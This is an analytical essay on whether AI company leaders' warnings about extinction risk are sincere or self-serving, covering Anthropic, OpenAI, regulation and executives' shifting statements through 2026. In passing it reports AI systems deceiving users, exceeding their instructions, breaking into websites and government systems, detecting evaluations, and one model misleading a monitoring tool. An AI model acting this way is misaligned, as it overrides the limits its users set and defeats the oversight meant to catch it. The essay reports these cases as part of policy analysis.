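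Marketing explains the July announcement better than it explains the September analysis. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading because it now thought the models had leaned towards the conclusion that let them carry on, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also reported that one of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was happening. A company trying to impress customers might boast that its model is very good at hacking, but it would be unlikely to add that the model could mislead a tool meant to monitor it.

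Some of the analysis does make Anthropic look good, because it shows newer models behaving better than the one they replaced. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its two replacements were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic says it is unsure how well the simulation's results apply to the real world.

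METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, will be able to check much of Anthropic's published account. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts for at least eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information with it. A false account would now be risky for Anthropic, which makes the published one more believable. The account is strong evidence about how these models behaved, and Anthropic was in the best position to provide it.

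### OpenAI holds back a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

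OpenAI gave up a model that customers wanted when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

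However, OpenAI lost only a fairly short amount of time. It said it would keep building on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the launch would have been. They already had GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only in September.

Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI was merely stirring up interest. Jackson's answer was that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of those dangers. The timing also makes a stunt somewhat less likely, since OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

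Ordinary business caution is harder to rule out. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and even a company that thought the idea of extinction was absurd might refuse to sell it. OpenAI also had reason to be careful because a scandal over a new release would have been unusually damaging that autumn. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

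The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet wasn't very demanding. On the day OpenAI shelved it, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the previous version, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The replacement scored about the same as that previous version on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI may have required only that a new model not be clearly worse than the last one. Its decision is good evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in tests, but it does little to show that the company's leaders fear a catastrophe.

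### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks like the most expensive of the three acts. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatens its sales to the military and to military contractors. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

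What a costly signal reveals depends on the losses the company expected when it acted, and Anthropic may not have foreseen such a severe response. But it kept fighting afterward, when it could presumably have tried to end the dispute by dropping its conditions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

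Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to hold out. Refusing to help with mass surveillance probably appeals to many customers and to the researchers the company wants to hire. It could also afford the loss, since investors valued it at over $1 trillion in November.

Even if the motive was pure principle, the dispute was about what a government might do with a model that follows orders. Someone could object to mass surveillance while believing there was no risk of AI escaping human control. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about extinction risk. It suggests that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of a sale, which makes it a little less likely that their other warnings are just salesmanship.

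### From today's models to extinction

Insiders' access gives them much better evidence about present systems than about the probability of extinction. Suppose a listener who puts the chance of extinction at 5% reads Anthropic's analysis and accepts all of it. Their estimate should rise to about 9.5% if they think such reckless behaviour is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, but stay at 5% if they think it is equally likely in both. Anthropic used its access to establish that the models were reckless, but that access can't show which of these assumptions is right, because nobody has been able to compare a world that was heading for extinction with one that wasn't.

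A defender of insiders could reply that their forecasts also reflect things they aren't allowed to publish. An employee who can't describe a frightening result can still put the risk at 20%, which is a good reason to give insiders' forecasts some extra weight. How much depends on what the companies are keeping back. Anthropic says the incidents of 2026 were more severe than anything it had reported before but were not a new kind of failure, and that it had described milder forms in earlier system cards. On that evidence, the secrets are more likely to be worse cases of known problems than something outsiders have never imagined. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic and covers only incidents it has disclosed.

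Insiders with similar access also draw different conclusions from it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By the end of September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

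The tests may be getting harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a likely test, an insider who has seen every result could be more confident than an outsider without being more accurate.

### What insiders leave out

Companies decide which of their discoveries to publish. According to Jackson, OpenAI apparently didn't tell officials for weeks that its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data. The August 2026 risk report that Amodei links to as an example of Anthropic's openness is a redacted version. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute was the one to report another incident involving Mythos 5, on August 4. Anthropic left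 that incident out of its September analysis, promising to assess it later.

There may be good reasons for each of these choices, since a full account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. Still, true statements can mislead people who hear only what a company selects. Suppose a company runs 100 tests and publishes the five most alarming results, while a rival runs the same tests and publishes the five most reassuring. The first company's model will look far more dangerous even if the two models are identical. Extra trust in insiders as witnesses should therefore depend on whether someone outside the company can see the other 95 results.

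### Builders as forecasters of society

The risk of extinction also depends on what people do. A forecaster has to judge whether companies would switch off a misbehaving system in time, whether governments would cooperate, and how quickly businesses would give AI control of things that matter. Training models prepares someone no better for these judgements than for giving policy advice.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues said they supported work on economics, fairness and policy but were setting it aside to concentrate on technical accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) returned to three of their problems, matched each to a real case and looked for what such technical frameworks fail to address. An engineer may know exactly why the cleaning robot breaks vases, but whether it keeps breaking them depends on who hears the complaints, who pays for the vases and whether anyone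 has the authority to unplug it.

Amodei now makes predictions well beyond engineering, such as that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a doctorate in biophysics and may be a good judge of how fast AI can find promising drugs. But how fast patients receive those drugs will also depend on clinical trials, regulators and hospital budgets, which someone who has spent a career approving medicines may well understand better.

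## The case that warnings serve the companies

Amodei's prediction that AI will cure most major diseases is obviously good advertising for AI. Some critics think warnings of catastrophe are too, and that the companies also benefit from them in other ways. Warnings could impress customers and investors, distract people from harm AI already does, lead to rules that hurt competitors, or make the person giving them seem like the right one to trust with the technology. These possibilities need separate checks, because a company can gain in one way while losing in another.

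### A product powerful enough to fear

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, described the incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to excite investors, since anything that could destroy the world must be worth a lot, and that frightening talk is an easy way to get attention. Warnings can also escalate without anyone lying. Ng writes that people who give a mild warning often get praise for it, give a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent.

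Anthropic's share price offers a rough test of whether caution serves the company. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), adding over $80 billion to the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion. If investors reliably reward caution this well, delaying a model no longer costs the company money, so a delay is weaker evidence that its leaders are worried.

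But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before and may have been recovering anyway. Investors may also have liked hearing that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems and that no incident had caused the delay. Amodei had little reason to expect the rise, since investors had reacted badly to talk of danger only two months earlier.

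Companies can also advertise their models' power without frightening anyone, as OpenAI did with its Mathematical Olympiad result. Warnings get more attention than a maths result, but they also give customers a reason to stay away and politicians a reason to intervene. Ng's argument works best for a small company that badly needs to be noticed, and none of the frontier companies is still in that position.

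### Looking away from present harm

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that they decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and that other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to an enormous harm that might happen later, which makes the documented harms seem small.

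Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the law were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating the wording of the *Statement on AI Risk*, and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

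This sequence fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. Europe's 2024 Act also contains extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models because lawmakers worried about large-scale risks, so alarm seems to have led to some additional regulation of the frontier companies.

Cigarette makers cast doubt on the danger of smoking because admitting it would have been ruinous, and Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry has always minimized the risk of catastrophe. If these industries found reassurance more profitable, their example gives some reason to doubt that alarm is the profitable choice for AI companies. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than agreeing on the strategy in secret.

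By 2026 the warnings were partly about harm that had already happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei relies heavily on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That attack did little economic damage, but he moves quickly from it to a swarm of agents that might take over the entire internet within 6–12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers thinking about the possible swarm may forget to ask who should pay for the attack on Hugging Face.

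### Rules that burden competitors

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they were supposed to restrain. It can happen even when a rule treats every company alike. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $40 billion, but 25% for a start-up with sales of $80 million. The large company might welcome the law because it keeps the start-up out of the market.

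Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can't monitor or recall those copies. A law that required continuing control over a model could therefore end open release. Ng accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including the makers of open models.

The best-known early example is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also called for independent audits. OpenAI would have needed a licence too, but it was already ahead and had the money and staff to get one. The requirement would have been harder on newcomers, who would have had to satisfy a regulator before they could catch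 up.

Altman also told the senators that he didn't want the rules to slow down small start-ups and open-source projects, and a capability threshold would have spared most of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, asked for an agency at the same hearing too. Someone with no wish to protect OpenAI could therefore support the proposal, so it is hard to infer Altman's motive from its content.

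In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed Senate Bill 1047, a Californian proposal for binding safety rules. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licensing in order to shut out rivals, it should have kept wanting it as its rivals multiplied. OpenAI's retreat therefore counts against a long-term capture strategy, but it also suggests that the company was not firmly committed to its 2023 proposal.

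### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Anthropic faced the same accusation. Jack Clark, a co-founder and the company's head of policy, had published an essay that called AI systems real and mysterious creatures and said some fear of them was appropriate. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

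Clark answered that Anthropic sold its models to thousands of start-ups and had learned from them that simple rules could help the whole industry, as long as a threshold protected small companies. He said the company would prefer a federal standard. It had supported California's Senate Bill 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, because the law was light and would produce evidence for later federal rules.

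On start-ups, Clark had the better of the exchange. The heavier duties in Senate Bill 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and hardly any start-up has that. Anthropic would also lose customers if start-ups failed. But Clark's reply doesn't dispose of a narrower charge. Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so the law cost it very little and might have cost a less forthcoming rival more. Its support was what one would expect whether it wanted safety or an advantage. (Sacks had interests too, having come to the job from venture capital.)

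Since then Anthropic has asked for much more. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures had felt like all that was possible but were not enough. He now wanted government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Sacks could reply that a richer company can afford heavier rules, and that Anthropic had just filed a draft for its stock listing, as The Decoder noted in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei attributed the change to Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had shown how dangerous frontier models could be to computer security. Both the company's wealth and its models' abilities had grown, so the timing of the change doesn't show which one led to it.

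### The responsible steward

Ng also says that alarm lets people cast themselves as saviours whose products, unlike their competitors', will be safe. Rod Trent, a technology blogger, puts this more harshly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), describing existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department.

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, makes the strongest version of the argument without accusing anyone of insincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. He says that people who already think of Amodei as the good AI executive will read his September essay as responsible leadership. But Karpf considers it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He argues that good intentions are easily warped, and that Anthropic's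 proposals all benefit the company and are open to revision whenever they get in its way.

Amodei openly says that looking responsible brings rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, the reward is useful because it makes other companies safer. The same reward would also lead a company that cared only about recruitment to adopt some of the same practices and talk about them just as warmly.

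Companies may be benefiting less from warnings, at least among the people who care most about AI risk. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the November announcement came as criticism was growing from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally. The announcement could have been an attempt to win that community back.

### Who would pay for pacing

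Karpf's claim that the proposals all favour Anthropic can be checked against Amodei's September essay. The essay proposes three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI has promised the same. Both companies take on some burden and risk embarrassment, although Karpf doubts that such evaluators could stay independent.

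The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Anthropic would accept limits at this step only if its rivals did too. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would save every member money and make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader, while customers would wait longer for better models. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would give companies time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage".

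The third step combines negotiations with China and continued controls on exports of advanced chips. A global agreement would restrain Anthropic along with everyone else, but the export controls do it little harm and hold back its Chinese competitors. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, which may be one reason its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

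The November essay replaces these steps with five principles for American law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's earlier *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). In the table below, the descriptions of the rules and of what Anthropic already does come from Parekh. The two middle columns are inferences about how each rule would work.

| Proposed rule | Who would gain | Who would pay | What Anthropic already does |
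|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | Regulators and the public | All frontier companies, especially the smaller ones | Publishes some assessments and incidents |
| Let government or licensed testers block releases and internal training | The public, testing firms, and companies with strong safeguards | Companies with weak safeguards | Has given no outsider a legal power to block its models |
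| Admit embedded evaluators | Regulators, and companies that already admit them | Companies that don't yet | Has begun to admit them |
| Wait before using a much better model to improve the next one | Companies just behind the leader | The leader | Waits 14 days |
| Block training or release if safety hasn't kept up with capability | The public, and companies with strong safety teams | Companies that have put speed first | Has delayed one training run and paused general releases |

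The waiting period fits Karpf's description least well. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The leading company would lose most by waiting because it has the best model for building the next one. Karpf says Anthropic is currently winning the race, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A law that reduced this advantage would help companies trying to catch up.

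But Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much weaker than the 60–90-day rule Amodei recommends for everyone. Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait, so they lose only the new model's added benefit. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, they lose 2.8 days' worth of work in a 14-day wait and would lose 18 in a 90-day wait. The six-week training delay is a larger sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

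Karpf would instead make companies pay for the damage their products do. In a newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he says that strictly enforced liability for hacking websites would soon persuade companies to slow down, and that the industry will never demand harsh penalties for itself. Amodei's second essay partly agrees with him. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its argument that complying with a new AI law should not protect companies from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to pass stronger laws. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic for doing too little about safety, strongly agrees with both points. Since people with no wish to enrich Anthropic want the same rules, the company's profit can't be the only reason to propose them.

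Still, Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care, and existing law already does much of that. Karpf wants a penalty that companies would fear, while Amodei is asking Congress to keep one that already exists.

A company can also call for a costly law at little expected cost to itself if its support barely changes the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and an essay by its chief executive raises the law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected cost of the essay is only $10 million, which the company could easily recover in goodwill.

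### The stock listing

Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went ahead with its listing two months later.

The listing is weak evidence that Amodei is lying about the danger. He believes the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, and staying in the lead takes a great deal of money. A sincere person with that theory would probably have listed the company, and so would a cynic. If nine in ten sincere executives and all cynics would have done it, the listing multiplies the odds that he is a cynic rather than sincere by only about 1.1.

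But Karpf grants that the worry is sincere. He claims that it comes second to commercial ambition, and the listing is much better evidence for that. Anthropic could have delayed the listing without a law or an agreement with OpenAI, though the delay would have cost money. The listing also gave Anthropic new shareholders with an interest in quick releases. The Straits Times treats the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60–90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of investor pressure.

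The timing of Amodei's three essays is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it first appears. One came out in June as Anthropic filed its draft, another in September as it prepared to list, and the third less than two weeks after trading began. But preparing the listing took about half a year, so almost anything he published in that time would have appeared near some step in it. Those months also included the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own security incidents, which would have given a worried executive plenty to write about.

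### Executives who play the danger down

If warning about AI risk helped companies, one would expect more technology executives to do it. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected executives' statements in late 2024 for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause human extinction. But among the current heads of the largest technology firms, Lovely found that only Elon Musk had said so explicitly. The others mostly promised enormous benefits and described the risks as manageable. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question.

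The situation had changed somewhat by September 2026. The table combines Lovely's findings with positions that Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Executive | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a long essay on AI's benefits in 2024, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer" | Wants the whole industry to slow down |
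| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone would "go extinct" | Supports slower progress, but not a stop |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Calls the direction of Amodei's plan correct |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Had warned of extinction for over a decade | Says "Dario is right" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Was "not at all worried" in 2023 about human-level AI arriving | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few companies |
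| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 | Wants each company to ensure its own safety |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology | Wants no new laws |

Microsoft has moved furthest toward accepting the warnings. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, now says that controlling something more capable than all of humanity would be an immense challenge, though he thinks Anthropic makes matters worse by treating Claude too much like a person. Zuckerberg and Huang have moved much less. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that customers won't want agents that disobey them, so companies already have a strong reason to make their models safe. Huang said that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe and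 otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Lovely's survey is strong evidence against the idea that alarm is good for technology companies in general. He also recounts a 2014 meeting, described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. So at least one executive considered alarm bad for business long before ChatGPT.

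The survey is weaker evidence about any particular company, because the companies sell different things. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, so a slowdown threatens its sales whoever is ahead. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has less to gain from rules that suit the leading AI developers. A cynic could say that the leading developers want the race slowed and everyone else wants it to continue, roughly as you would expect if each were acting in its own interest.

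But the cynic then has trouble explaining the years in between. Lovely found that Altman and Amodei both became more cheerful in public as their companies grew, and he blames pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If cheerfulness was profitable in 2024, their alarm in 2026 needs another explanation, and the security incidents are an obvious one. The cynic would have to argue that investors' preferences had reversed within two years, just as both companies were preparing to list their shares.

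Some of the executives' other proposals deserve the same suspicion as Amodei's. Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and the industry would probably have to fund it. Musk suggests that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models, because they have an incentive to keep one another honest. They do have that incentive, but the testing would also give them an early look at a rival's product.

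### Motives and truth

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and he listed wanting a lot of money among their reasons for building AI. But he thinks they are mainly desperate. In his view, they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, expect others to build it if they stop, and want someone to step in.

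Krueger's history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear of AI, but they could still profit from it, as fire insurers do when householders worry about fire. Such profits would not be a reason to think the danger isn't real.

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. A listener who learns that an executive would have given the same warning whatever the facts should return to the estimate of the danger they had before hearing it, not a lower one. If having a motive to make a claim showed that the claim was false, AI would have to be both safe, because Amodei has a motive to warn about it, and dangerous, because Huang has a motive to play down the risk.

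Although Ng is interested in incentives, he draws a similar conclusion. He says that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses that he sympathizes with open-source AI.

### How marketing and belief would differ

Motives are hard to see directly, but in some situations a company that only wanted to sell its product would behave differently from one that feared it.

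Sincere warnings are easier to distinguish from marketing when a specific bill is close to passing. A company that warns about AI only as marketing will endorse regulation in general, then fight the bills that would bind it. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern on Senate Bill 1047. Anthropic's record on the bill is mixed. It asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told California's governor that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opposing a single bill is weak evidence of insincerity, because someone who is terrified of AI can still think a law is badly drafted. That explanation would be much less plausible for a company that opposed every binding bill for years.

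Another test of a company's warnings is whether it acts on them before its competitors do. Zuckerberg made this point against Amodei when he said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without first calling on everyone else to do the same. Since then, Anthropic has paused general releases, and Parekh reports that it is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work. Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

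Even a sincere company might refuse to slow down alone, because it expects a less careful rival to take its place. That concern can excuse Anthropic's choice of 14 days over 90, but not a company's failure to take steps that rivals couldn't exploit, such as supporting tougher penalties for every company including itself. Whether a company takes those steps is therefore better evidence of what it believes.

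Private conversations would be even better evidence, because the speakers have nobody to sell to. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine. This is some evidence, but it comes from an anonymous insider vouching for other insiders.

Anthropic will soon provide more evidence. Amodei has said that it will postpone its next training run beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and that the 14-day wait may grow. If Anthropic extended either delay after its share price fell, or while a rival was pulling ahead, that would be much harder to explain as marketing than the original announcement.

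## The case that companies understate the danger

Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic about AI as their companies grew, which is odd if alarm helps their business. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claims that executives soften their words in public. If he is right, an executive could be more worried than even a frightening speech suggests.

### Why a worried company might sound calm

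A bank considering an AI agent to handle its payments wants to hear that the agent does what it's told. An executive can tell the bank that a future superintelligence might be lethal and still make the sale, but can't easily say the same of the product. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger drew this distinction when he backed Coxon, stressing that the risk from current models remained low and that superintelligence was his worry. He may well be right, but an employee who thought the current risk was higher would find it much harder to say so.

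Frankness can also hurt a company in court. On November 16, 2026, Senator Sanders posted that California was suing OpenAI for "knowingly" building AI models without safeguards (the post appears in Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). If a case depends on what a company knew, an employee's message calling a model dangerous helps the plaintiff, so the company's lawyers have good reason to want fewer such messages.

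Anthropic has told investors that its outspokenness about AI safety is a risk to its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern understandable.

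Investors have less direct control over what Anthropic's leaders say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer shares to the public, states on its cover that the founders' own company holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust elects most of the directors. Outside shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for writing an alarming essay, though they can sell their shares.

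Employees are more exposed. One researcher's blog post will hardly move the value of a trillion-dollar company, but it might annoy the researcher's manager. Suppose the researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks the post carries a 10% risk of dismissal. Publishing it then costs $300,000 on average. (OpenAI also used to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it.)

Companies also usually review their employees' research before publication. In late 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru objected and soon left. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out anyway, with Emily Bender among its authors. If reviewers stopped some similar papers, outsiders would underestimate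 the danger.

Some people understate the danger without any pressure from an employer. A researcher who privately puts the risk of extinction at 30% might tell a senator 10%, or mention only "serious risks", because 30% would sound unhinged. Nobody can measure how common this is from public statements alone. It's more useful to compare what the same person or company says at different times and to different audiences.

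### Altman from 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman has the longest public record of any of the chief executives.

| Date | Occasion | What Altman said or did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Personal blog | Called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
| June 2015 | Public remarks | Said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime |
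| January 2023 | Interview with a venture-capital newsletter | Described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" |
| May 2023 | Senate hearing and public statement | Asked for licensing, then signed the extinction statement |
| November 2023 | Interview | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| September 2024 | Essay, *The Intelligence Age* | Left out extinction and discussed disruption to jobs |
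| Late 2024 | Fox News interview | Said an AI that takes charge of humans didn't seem to be "where things are heading" |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing | Called government approval before release "disastrous" |
| September 2026 | Debate over slowing AI | Supported slower progress, but not a stop |

Most of these statements don't contradict one another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently call AI the greatest threat to humanity, ask governments to make it a priority, and say that we probably won't all go extinct. Only the June 2015 remark, which sounds like a joke, implies a much higher chance.

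Altman may never have changed his mind about the odds, but he did change which half of his opinion he mentioned. In February 2015 he had no AI company to protect, while by 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Someone who heard only his 2024 statements could easily think his estimate was lower than it is, even if he said nothing false.

Altman's defenders can reply that views should change with evidence. ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked, which was encouraging for anyone who had feared that machines wouldn't understand what people meant. But in 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the same technology who had stayed out of the big companies, became one of the most prominent people warning about extinction. If everyone was looking at the same encouraging evidence, it's a little suspicious that the person selling the product was the one who relaxed. The defense is stronger for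 2026, when Altman supported slower progress after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

In the spring of 2023, Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) then published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials for a weaker AI Act. He obtained them from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

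Drafts of the EU's AI Act put the strictest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on systems in a "high-risk" category. In a September 2022 paper for officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It opposed an amendment that would have added to the category any system whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties.

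OpenAI did most of this lobbying in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which weakens the contrast with Altman's tour. GPT-3 posed no risk of an AI takeover, so a company could honestly believe that it needed few rules and that its successors would need many. OpenAI told Perrigo that officials had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a lot since. It also said it had supported the separate category for powerful general models.

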